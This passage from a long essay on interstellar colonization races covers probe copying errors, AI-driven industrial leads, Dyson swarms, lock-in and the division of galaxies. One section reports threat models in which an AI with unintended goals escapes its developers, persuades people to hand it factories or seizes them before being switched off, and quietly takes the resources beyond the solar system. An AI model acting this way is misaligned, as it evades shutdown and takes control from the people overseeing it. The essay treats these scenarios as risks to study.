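where S_d is the level at which copying fails and k sets the overall pace. Kowald sets q at 0.95 and S_d at 0.1, and chooses k so that copying takes 500 years at first. The probes fly at a hundredth of light speed between stars five light-years apart. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They break down after 45 generations and never get beyond 225 light-years, a distance that perfect probes would cover in 45,000 years.

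In the model, a breakdown is inevitable whenever q is below 1, because S eventually falls to the critical level. Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid this, but argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy means more inspections and more rejected parts, which slow copying. Engineers who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars than probes that can copy themselves forever.

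This is plausible for explorers but much less so for rivals who want to hold distant stars permanently. A group with Kowald's hasty probes would lose everything beyond 225 light-years to anyone with better ones. If each generation lost 0.1 per cent of its function instead of 5 per cent, the probes would still fail eventually, but only after about 2,300 generations, enough to travel 230,000 light-years in hops of 100. Engineers might avoid a steady decline by calibrating new tools against something that doesn't wear out, such as a wavelength of light, instead of against the old tools.

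Ellery considers a deliberate limit on the number of generations. In most human cells, the caps on the ends of the chromosomes shorten at each division, which stops the cells dividing after about 50 rounds. If each hop covered 100 light-years, a similar counter would stop the wave about 5,000 light-years from home. But Ellery finds that such counters are vulnerable to runaway replication, as in cancer. An error that disabled the counter would let the affected lineage keep spreading after the others had stopped, so selection would strongly favour that error.

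### Mutants that consume other probes

A mutant might treat other probes as raw material. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) simulated this on a network of 500 stars, each able to support 20,000 of the original probes. With plenty of room, the originals multiplied at a rate of 0.6 per million years. The mutant predators could multiply only by consuming originals, and died at a rate of 1 per million years.

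In the basic simulation, both populations rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years before settling down. They should settle at roughly 1,000 originals and 430 predators per star, according to Forgan's equations. That leaves the originals at about a twentieth of the number each star could support, but they don't die out. They also survived when Forgan varied growth rates, resources or travel between stars, although the cycles then continued.

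Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that mutants would probably still be able to use ordinary resources. In their model, the originals grow at a rate of 1 and turn into mutants at a rate of 0.01. The mutants grow at a rate of 0.95 on ordinary resources and die at a rate of 0.2. Starting from 300 of each, the originals soon die out and the mutants multiply exponentially. The same happens if mutation occurs only once. The mutants outlast the originals, despite growing more slowly on ordinary resources, because they also consume the originals.

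Chen and colleagues don't see this as a problem for someone who only wants probes to fill the galaxy, because the mutants do that too. They advise against programming altered probes to shut down, since a fault in the shutdown program might create mutants that could live only on the originals, which would stop the total number of probes growing exponentially. Launchers who care what the probes do on arrival should be much more worried, because in this model the galaxy fills up with probes that no longer have the original program.

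Wiley argues that predators would rarely catch probes at the frontier, because those probes leave each system at top speed, heading outward, and predators that stop to copy themselves lose as much time as the probes do. Predators that stopped less often could overtake the probes in one direction, but not in every direction. The example wave would also cross the whole Milky Way in under 400,000 years, a small part of one of Forgan's cycles. Predators are therefore a greater danger to the regions behind the frontier, where the outcome depends on how well settled colonies can defend themselves.

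### Ten years of checking

Checking each copy more carefully helps preserve the launchers' goals but may slow the wave. In the example wave, each generation takes 383 years, and 500 generations cover 50,000 light-years. If one copy in 1,000 has altered goals, 61 per cent of lineages still have the original goals after 500 generations. If one in a million does, the figure is 99.95 per cent.

Suppose the lower error rate requires ten extra years of checking in each generation, during which the colony's industry doesn't grow. The wave slows by 2.5 per cent and takes 5,000 years longer to cover 50,000 light-years. By then, a hasty lineage that skipped the checks would be 13 generations, or about 1,300 light-years, ahead. The hasty lineage would take 38 generations to get one generation ahead, so the careful lineage could compete on nearly equal terms within about 3,800 light-years of home. Beyond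 that, it would find more and more systems already taken.

The hasty lineage loses this advantage if its errors kill too many colonies. A colony that fails because of a copying error has the same effect on the wave as a seed that dies in flight. In the example, losing 30 per cent of colonies would slow the wave about as much as ten years of checking, so haste wins at the frontier unless the checks would have saved at least that share. An error that changes a colony's goals without damaging its industry doesn't slow the hasty lineage.

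Although any single lineage would be unlikely to mutate, an error rate of one in a million would still produce 100,000 altered probes over 100 billion replications across the galaxy. Most would be no faster than the originals and would stay rare. A mutant lineage has to advance 0.2 per cent faster than the rest to gain one generation in 500, and dropping a dormant goal saves far less than that. A mutation that made colonies skip the ten years of checking would be much more dangerous, because it would speed them up by 2.6 per cent and also allow further mutations.

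Careful lineages can reduce this danger by making the checks faster. A computer could compare 10 gigabytes of instructions with a master copy in seconds. Tests of machinery and learned behaviour might take years, but a colony that stays at a star for 272 years could run them while its industry grows, using resources instead of extra time. If each colony spent 1 per cent of its resources this way, the wave would arrive about 135 years late after 50,000 light-years. That is about a third of a generation, so a mutant that skipped the checks would gain very little.

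### How many generations selection has to work with

Hanson says selection can shape colonists' behaviour only if there are enough generations, the colonists vary enough and their descendants resemble them enough. The table shows how much the length of each hop matters over 50,000 light-years.

| Length of each hop | Generations | Lineages unchanged at 1 error in 1,000 | Lineages unchanged at 1 error in a million | Delay from ten extra years per generation |
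|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.5% | 50,000 years |
| 100 light-years | 500 | 61% | 99.95% | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 50 | 95% | 99.995% | 500 years |
| 25,000 light-years | 2 | 99.8% | 99.9998% | 20 years |

If colonization takes only one or two hops per galaxy, as Ord thinks possible, selection would have almost no opportunity to act. Even if one copy in 1,000 went wrong, nearly every lineage would keep the launchers' goals. Launchers who delayed a direct launch by ten years might still lose a star to a rival, but they would be choosing to delay with their original goals intact.

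Beyond the galaxy, Hanson's limit of a million light-years per voyage would mean at least 16,500 generations before a wave reached the edge of the reachable universe. At one error per 1,000 generations, practically no lineage would arrive unchanged, while at one per million, 98 per cent would. But ten years of checking at each stop would slow a wave with hops of nearly a million light-years by only about one part in 100,000, so a hasty lineage would gain very little by skipping it.

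Accurate copying also preserves any differences the colonists had at the start, so it would protect the Locusts' goals as well as the Eudaimonians'. Hanson suggests that one or two colonists determined to win at any cost might be enough to make the whole frontier behave that way, given enough generations. The number of generations needed depends on how much speed the others give up. If the Eudaimonians in the example wave were impatient and spent a tenth of every colony's resources on good lives along the way, then after 500 generations they would be about 1,400 years, or less than four generations, behind the Locusts.

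## Turning a lead in AI on Earth into a share of the universe

Nobody can build a seed probe yet, but companies and governments are already competing to build the AI that might one day design and run them. Some writers think that whoever wins this competition could end up with much of the reachable universe. Their argument needs six things to happen:

1. One side gets ahead in AI and stays ahead long enough to use its lead.
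2. Its AI runs factories that build more factories, so its industry outgrows everyone else's.
3. That industry moves into space and captures more of the Sun's energy than any rival does.
4. The energy pays for faster probes, or for more of them.
5. The probes reach most star systems first.
6. Their owner keeps those systems.

Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, all six would happen only about a quarter of the time. Earlier sections covered the last three steps, which take place among the stars. The first three take place on Earth and around the Sun, and much less research has been done on them.

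### How long leads in AI last

The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between the end of that lead and June 2026, 17 other models took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models if its own next model takes the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 passed it and led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for over six months. Other leads are too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference represents about a week of progress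 and is far smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

Countries' leads last longer. Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models behind by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

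A small percentage gap in AI performance can represent months of work, even when some measures make the United States and China look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford's AI Index. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. That is only 5 per cent of the leading score, but seven months of progress at the recent rate.

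Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. So a group with enough computers isn't far behind, even if it does no AI research of its own.

These figures may be a poor guide to a period in which AI does most AI research. The leader's better models could then help it build the next ones faster, and public scores wouldn't show how far ahead an unreleased model was. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive military lead would need a sudden jump of this kind. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up by building their own systems. They could also recognize the danger and attack the leader's data centres before it gained that lead.

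### From better AI to more factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI-driven growth to start later in physical industry than in AI research, and to be slower. A company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots.

Forethought estimates in two ways that a fully automated industry would first double in roughly a year. The first starts from American manufacturers, which produce about $2.6 of value a year with every $5.4 of buildings and machines. They could in principle duplicate their equipment in about two years, or sooner if AI ran the factories day and night. The second starts from a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for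 the robots to work in lengthens this estimate to a year or two, but AI could replace the paid engineers, which shortens it again.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought guesses that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and takes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time. It bases this limit on biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, an industry that began by doubling every year would be doubling about every three weeks in less than six years.

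Forethought's podcast *How fast is post-AGI growth?* also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. This gives the starting figure some support, though both estimates assume that AI can already do the work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident of such growth.

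Two of the disputes are about specific bottlenecks. Some people expect slow chip production to hold industry back, while a reply in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that chips are too small a part of the necessary equipment to do so. A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* argues that solar power limits how fast a factory can copy itself. This seems a stronger objection to the shortest doubling times than chip production. If a solar panel took six months to collect the energy needed to make another, an industry that ran on such panels would take at least about four months to double, however good its robots were. The limit would be looser in space, because a panel at Mercury's distance from the Sun gets nearly seven times as much light as one near Earth.

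The country with the best AI also might not expand its industry fastest. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two sides have equal industries with the same doubling time T, and one begins its automated growth a time d before the other. When the follower begins, the leader's industry is

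2^(d/T)

times as large. The table gives this ratio for the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, for a lead of six months, and for the longest gap between the United States and China. The percentages are the leader's share if both sides then grow into the same pool of unclaimed matter until it runs out.

| Doubling time | 7-week lead | 6-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 times (52%) | 1.4 times (59%) | 2.2 times (69%) |
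| 3 months | 1.5 times (59%) | 4 times (80%) | 25 times (96%) |
| 1 month | 3 times (75%) | 64 times (98.5%) | 16,000 times (99.99%) |

The same lead can therefore be nearly worthless or overwhelming. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. For industry, nobody can give one without knowing the doubling time.

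If growth accelerates, a lead becomes more valuable over time. In the example where the doubling time falls from a year to three weeks, a six-month head start gives the leader a 1.4-fold advantage at first and about an 11-fold advantage by the end.

A follower may also begin with more factories. If it has twice the leader's industrial capacity, the leader needs a head start of one doubling time to match it. If industry doubled every year and China started with twice the capacity of the United States, China's average lag of seven months would not be enough for the United States to overtake it. If industry doubled every month, a twofold difference in starting size would hardly matter.

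The ratio doesn't last if both sides reach the same ceiling. Say each has its own territory, which can support 1,024 times its starting industry, and both double every month. With a six-month head start, the leader is 64 times as large as the follower from month 6 until month 10, when the leader fills its territory. In month 13 it is eight times as large, and in month 16 the two are equal.

If both sides instead draw on one pool of matter, they exhaust it while the leader is still 64 times as large as the follower, and the leader can keep 98.5 per cent of the matter for good. The leader could also preserve its lead by stopping the follower's growth, for example by destroying its launch sites. A head start has no permanent effect on the two sides' resources unless the leader does one of these things before the follower catches up.

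### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Once AI can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output and better technology. Growth may then get faster as the economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

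Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's initial output and k sets the pace. Doubling an economy's size also doubles its growth rate, so the larger of two economies pulls away even if both start on the same day.

Suppose one side begins with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and k is set so that the larger economy would become infinite in year 30.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
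|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 94% |
| 29.9 | 18,000 | 119 | 99.3% |

No real economy can become infinite, so the leader's share of output depends on how close growth gets to that point before something stops it. The leader has 86 per cent when its output doubles every 18 months, but doesn't pass 99 per cent until it doubles in about four weeks.

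The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks an early lead in AI could take the United States past half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (Eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent, so the comparison only works for the ratio of American output to everyone else's.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

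No country makes everything it needs. A sudden end to trade would cut off parts of the chip supply chain, for example, and might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought replies that a leader could withdraw from trade gradually, or accept a brief loss if its economy was about to start doubling every few weeks.

Forethought is least sure about copying. A follower can buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own AI on the outputs of the leader's. The leader's companies also have good reasons to help followers. If German workers used American AI to learn how to build better robots in existing German factories, American firms would profit, but Germany would have the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many such sales, which would make its own citizens poorer at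 first.

Members of a winning bloc might also worry about being outgrown in turn. If 51 of 100 equal members could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a single government might prevent this.

It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the version it considers most likely, the United States and its allies extend their current export controls on AI chips. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this, a large omission given that some of them have nuclear weapons.

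### Taking the Sun's energy

Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead for long. Forethought imagines one that produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once that technology reaches its limits, the others can catch up. But if the country takes the solar system's resources before then, the others have too few resources left to catch up. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use unclaimed resources in space to turn a temporary technological advantage into a permanent material one.

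Space offers vastly more energy than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of what the Sun emits. But Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system or only 60 per cent. If it took only 60 per cent, going into space would preserve its lead but not increase it.

Jordan Stone divides the competition into three stages. In the first, one side might gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or through self-copying machines. If nobody does, one side might gain control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen, the competition moves out to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the second about 30 per cent, with almost nothing left for the third.

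Stone thinks construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years. Much less than a full swarm would be enough to dominate. Stone says 0.1 per cent of one would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth. That figure seems wrong however it is read, because a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 20 billion times the power humanity now uses. Stone's number would be right for a complete swarm of one-third-efficient collectors, compared with the sunlight reaching Earth. The correction doesn't weaken the argument, because even with such collectors, 0.1 per cent of a swarm would supply more than 6 billion times the power humanity now uses.

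An early start would also make it expensive to catch up. By Stone's figures, collectors that power the construction of more collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover had spent $500 million to begin, a rival that started four years later would need $40 billion to match it at once. Stone projects that near the end of construction, after about 36 years, the first mover would have about five times as much energy as the second. If they split the Sun's output in that ratio, the first would have 83 per cent.

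A first mover might hide what it was doing by posing as an asteroid-mining company, or by working on the far side of the Sun. Stone is only about 20 per cent sure this could work, and doesn't expect it to work for long.

Stone also notes that one side could build its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the other's. This might leave a single winner, though not necessarily the side that started first. A ring of collectors at a quarter of another ring's distance from the Sun needs only a sixteenth of the area to intercept the same light, so a latecomer with heat-resistant collectors could take light from a much larger swarm. Heat would eventually limit how close the collectors could get. A flat black collector that radiates from both sides reaches about 60 °C at Earth's distance from the Sun and nearly 800 °C at a tenth of it.

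One reader of Stone's essay agreed that a year's lead would be decisive, but argued that for this reason no one would get one. Any group able to build a swarm could also build self-copying factories on Earth, and none would forgo a year of exponential growth. Stone replied that a weaker country might still get a lead by putting far more of its resources into space than its rivals, or by using mines and factories it already had there. This is plausible if the rivals don't notice or lack the resources to respond, but neither can be counted on.

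Another reader guessed that industry has so much room to grow on Earth that one side would gain a decisive advantage before anyone needed to go into space. If so, the second stage would add little. Stone accepted that this was possible.

Others questioned the construction times, which Stone conceded were a subjective opinion based partly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation. One reader pointed out that a million-tonne colony that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, ignoring limits such as waste heat. A more sceptical reader likened the gap between present space technology and a self-copying factory in deep space to that between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing that gap quickly, the sceptic argued, would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could keep secret. The sceptic's objection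 suggests a longer wait for the first self-copying factory, while the other suggests that such factories would then spread faster.

### Companies, states and AI systems with their own goals

The leader discussed so far has mostly been a country, but a company's lead would work differently. Forethought thinks it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more factories and equipment than everyone else combined before that monopoly ended. The world has about $400 trillion of productive equipment and buildings. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with less than $1.7 trillion if it doubled them only once a year.

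The nine months are also much longer than the typical stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. The company would also need its government not to intervene. But a company can more easily refuse to sell a technology than a country full of competing firms can. Forethought expects a small group that had seized control of a government to have a similar advantage, since it could use obedient AI to run the economy and block any trade that helped rivals.

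An AI system might also pursue goals that its developers never intended. Katzke and Futerman argue that developers are most likely to lose control during the sudden jump in ability that a decisive lead requires. If they did, the company or country that built the system would no longer hold the lead.

Copies of one AI might share goals and so cooperate better than the firms of a single country. It would matter less which country had built the AI, because a rival that stole it might copy its goals along with its abilities, and both countries' factories could then work toward those goals. But an AI with its own goals would not openly control any factories or launch sites at first. It would have to persuade people to provide them, or take them before anyone could switch it off.

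*How to Make the Future Better* describes a relatively mild outcome in which an AI that cares somewhat about people takes over without violence. The AI leaves them a flourishing society on Earth, with nearly everything they have now, but takes control of the resources outside the solar system, which make up nearly everything they might have reached.

### From the Sun to the stars

A lead in industry can produce an enormous lead in arrival time, but only if the follower has stopped growing. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both industries double every year, so the leader has 1.5 times the follower's resources. If both launch on the same day and speed depends on resources, as in Sandberg's model, the leader might fly at γ = 4.5 and the follower at γ = 3. The leader would then reach a target a million light-years away about 35,000 years before the follower.

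The follower could do much better by waiting. After seven months it would have as much as the leader had at launch, so its probes could fly at γ = 4.5 and arrive only seven months behind. If it waited 19 months, it could launch at γ = 9 and arrive more than 19,000 years before the leader. Each side would therefore want to keep growing until it ran short of matter or energy. How the Sun's output was divided at that point would matter more than who was ahead in AI at the start, although the AI lead might have determined that division.

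Once probes can't fly any faster, launching first matters again. The one-tonne probes described earlier fly at γ = 12, and a sixth of the collected sunlight goes into their motion. At that efficiency, a complete Dyson swarm could launch a probe to every star in the Milky Way in about six weeks. A leader that finished its swarm seven months before its rival could launch anything would have time to send a probe to every one of those stars.

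But a rival could claim stars without a complete swarm. With a thousandth of one, it could launch probes in seven months to about 1.2 billion stars, or half a per cent of those in the galaxy. To keep those stars from the rival, the leader would have to launch to them first, stop the rival from building even a thousandth of a swarm, or take the systems by force after the rival's probes had landed.

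Stone gives the third stage almost no weight because several owners of Dyson swarms would probably prevent any one of them from reaching every star first. This is a good reason to doubt that one side would take the whole galaxy at that stage, but the stage could still matter because each owner's share could depend heavily on who launched first.

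## What waiting costs, and which early choices become permanent

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Bostrom, estimates what humanity loses by settling space late. Starlight is already going unused, and the starlight of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, could support about 10²³ people at a time. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay loses the chance of about 100 trillion human lives. To a utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

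Bostrom concluded instead that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades' delay loses only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while a catastrophe that ended humanity before launch would lose all of them. By this reckoning, lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom accepted that anyone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, since advanced technology might greatly extend those people's lives. But that argument is for speeding up medicine, and it gives little reason to launch seed probes.

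Waiting also means losing galaxies, because cosmic expansion carries some out of reach each year. On Ord's figures, this loss is small too. A century's delay loses 300 to 400 of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, or about one in 50 million. A million years' delay loses about one in 5,000. The loss takes 50 million years to reach 1 per cent and about a billion to reach 20 per cent. These proportions are nearly the same for any probe travelling at 2 to 100 per cent of light speed.

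Ord therefore thinks a year's wait is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. Ord gives the same threshold for an improvement in speed, but one part in 15 billion would be enough, because the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of speed. Ord had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that receding galaxies don't justify a "grand strategy of haste".

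### What a rival adds to the price

Suppose instead that two sides each control half of a Dyson swarm, their probes have the same top speed, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If they launched together, each could expect half of the galaxies. If one side waits, it loses every galaxy the other has already launched to, because a follower at equal speed never catches up. If the other side needs T years to launch to every galaxy, a side that waits w years loses a fraction w/T of its share, and all of it once w reaches T.

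The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design. A side with half a swarm would need 12 hours to launch to every galaxy in reach if each payload weighed 30 grams, or about 22,800 years if each weighed 500 tonnes.

| Delay | Lost to cosmic expansion | Lost to a rival with 30 g payloads | Lost to a rival with 500 t payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 2 trillion | everything | 1 part in 8 million |
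| 1 century | 1 part in 50 million | everything | 0.4% |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 | everything | everything |

Even against the slow rival, waiting a century loses more than 200,000 times as much to the rival as to cosmic expansion, so almost all the urgency comes from rivalry. That urgency disappears if no rival can launch during the wait, or if probes are still improving fast enough for the later launch to overtake the earlier one.

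The columns also show different kinds of loss, because a galaxy that passes out of reach is lost to everyone, while one that a rival takes can still be used. If the waiting side thinks its rival would use a galaxy 90 per cent as well as it would, it loses a tenth of its share's value when the rival takes the whole share. That is still far more than it would lose to a century of cosmic expansion, but two groups that wanted nearly the same future would have much less reason to race than two that despised each other's plans.

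### How a choice becomes permanent

Lock-in is a state of affairs that lasts indefinitely because nobody can reverse it. In a colonization race, it can begin at launch, long before any probe arrives.

Launchers who change their minds can send an order after a probe at light speed, but it reaches the destination first only if the delay in sending it is shorter than the probe's total lag behind light. At 0.99c, launchers have 505 years to reconsider a probe to a star 50,000 light-years away, but at 0.9999c they have only about five. A higher speed therefore protects a probe from rivals but leaves its launchers less time to change their minds. If the probe carries only enough fuel to brake, they can't bring it home, but they can still order it to shut down, fly past or do something different on arrival.

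A probe's goals can also become permanent if each generation copies them accurately and none has the authority to revise them. People might fix goals this way without planning to shape the universe. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario about delaying superintelligence, expects some religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others to do the same to prove their loyalty. Another doubts that many would do this, and would be surprised if any group of settlers kept the same doctrine for more than a few thousand years.

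History supports the second view, but it may be a poor guide here. Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems don't have to age, and life extension might keep human leaders in office indefinitely.

Most colonies of a fast-expanding civilization will be too far away to ever send a message home, so people there can't learn of their mistakes and help correct them. But by Ord's estimate, neighbouring groups of galaxies can exchange hundreds of messages and replies before the expansion of the universe separates them in about 150 billion years. After that, each group keeps whatever society it has. Ord sees some benefit in this separation, because a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the others and each might have more freedom to run its own affairs.

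Isolation also makes possession permanent, because outsiders can no longer try to take a system from its first owner. Before isolation, a stronger fleet might still succeed, at least if defenders have only a small advantage.

### Probes that wait for orders

Launchers could leave open the most important choice, what to use each star system for, by sending probes that obey later orders, as Shulman suggests. Each probe would claim a system, build industry and defences, and wait for instructions.

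Orders sent at the speed of light could follow the probes long after launch. If the probes could maintain 0.99c, an order sent some 165 million years after them could still reach every galaxy they could. Within the Milky Way, an order sent 10,000 years after launch would reach a star 50,000 light-years away in year 60,000, about 9,500 years after a probe travelling at 0.99c.

Making the signal detectable is a harder problem. Ord notes that today's television broadcasts will eventually reach the edge of the reachable universe, but they will be so spread out and stretched that nobody may be able to detect them. Launchers would need very powerful beams or relay stations along the way.

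The probes also have to hold their star systems while they wait for orders. An idle probe would be easy to dislodge, so it has to grow, and any probes it launches have to wait for orders too. Launchers therefore have to fix the duty to wait as a goal at launch, along with the rules for recognizing a genuine order and for what to do if none ever comes. They couldn't easily repair a mistake in those rules, because a probe that no longer recognized its owners would ignore the correction.

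Waiting probes would also make their transmitter extremely valuable, because whoever seized it could decide what happened in billions of galaxies. Launchers could require several independent groups to approve each order, but then any one group might block a decision that the others thought urgent.

Authority over the probes could be set to lapse unless people renewed it. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends expiry clauses like this for major new institutions, citing Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. A colony 1,000 light-years away would learn of a renewal 1,000 years late, so it would need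 rules for the interval.

Orders from home can therefore keep a system's purpose changeable for a very long time, which can partly make up for the inability to recall probes. They can't restore contact with a region that has passed out of reach. They could transfer a system to a new owner only if the old owner's probes obeyed an order to give it up.

### Competition or a single controller

Assadi warns that if nobody is in control before the probes leave, there may be an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

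Assadi uses the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity, and nobody at the time could have organized the world to stop it.

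If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when Assadi's three conditions (world government, strong coordination and strong defence) are all missing, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50 per cent chance of no strong defence if both are missing has to accept at least an 18 per cent chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction. Putting each of the three figures at 20 per cent would bring the result below 1 per cent, but that would take a lot of confidence about politics and weapons that don't yet exist.

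A world government might not last. Assadi observes that even a million years of rule would be only a small part of the time Earth has left. But a government that survived just long enough to launch probes with fixed goals could shape other galaxies for billions of years after it collapsed.

This is also the best reason to fear a single controller. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable because its leaders would see no better society abroad and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government with no competitors would slowly decay. That decay might eventually free the people on Earth, but not a colony whose founders had left with the old regime's instructions.

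Forethought suggests making a single winner less likely by developing AGI through a multilateral project, or by giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in making chips. It acknowledges that these measures could encourage an arms race.

If probes can fly directly to other galaxies, a hasty or malicious controller seems a more immediate threat than selection. Selection would have only two or three generations to act, while a single controller has to fix the probes' goals only once.

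### Whether the first shares should last

Dividing the universe among many owners before launch might avoid both dangers, but it leaves open whether the first division should be final. The dispute became more concrete in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as making sure the world is ready when superintelligence arrives.

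In the scenario's epilogue, people receive shares of the resources in space and can sell them. Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among about 8 billion people would give each person two or three. But rich people could buy galaxies from poor people, so those who were wealthy before superintelligence might permanently own much of the universe.

One critic argues that this inequality would affect how long people live, not just what luxuries they have. Running a mind uses energy, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic compares the plan to the privatization of Russian state companies in the 1990s, when many citizens sold their vouchers cheaply and a few people ended up in control. He or she also warns that anyone who expects the division to be final will take reckless risks to get rich before it happens.

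A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that sales would go so far, because all the money on Earth could buy out at most a small minority of the owners. That would limit cash purchases, but a buyer might instead offer a share of the galaxies' future output.

The same commenter objects to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another participant replies that, after centuries of religious war, agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals people have tried. The scenario also bans slavery and torture, with the caveat that defining them precisely might take help from advanced AI.

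Some people reject the whole question. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the assumption that today's property rights will survive superintelligence and let shareholders trade stock in AI companies for galaxies. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends liberal institutions, including property rights, against calls for a radical transition. It points out that Marx predicted falling wages and concentrated power, and wrongly concluded that capitalism had to go. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and political power is more widely shared.

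The comparison with Marx is a good argument for institutions that can correct themselves, but a weaker one for permanent shares. Industrial countries had more than a century to extend the vote, regulate work and tax wealth, whereas nobody could impose a later reform on an owner in a galaxy beyond contact.

The critic of the epilogue offers two alternatives: forbidding people to sell their shares, or assigning only the region within 1,000 light-years now and letting later generations decide who gets each shell beyond it. At the density of stars that Sandberg assumes, that region would contain about 17 million stars, less than one in 10,000 of those in the Milky Way, so nearly everything would remain unassigned. One reader objected that people might copy themselves to win more in later rounds.

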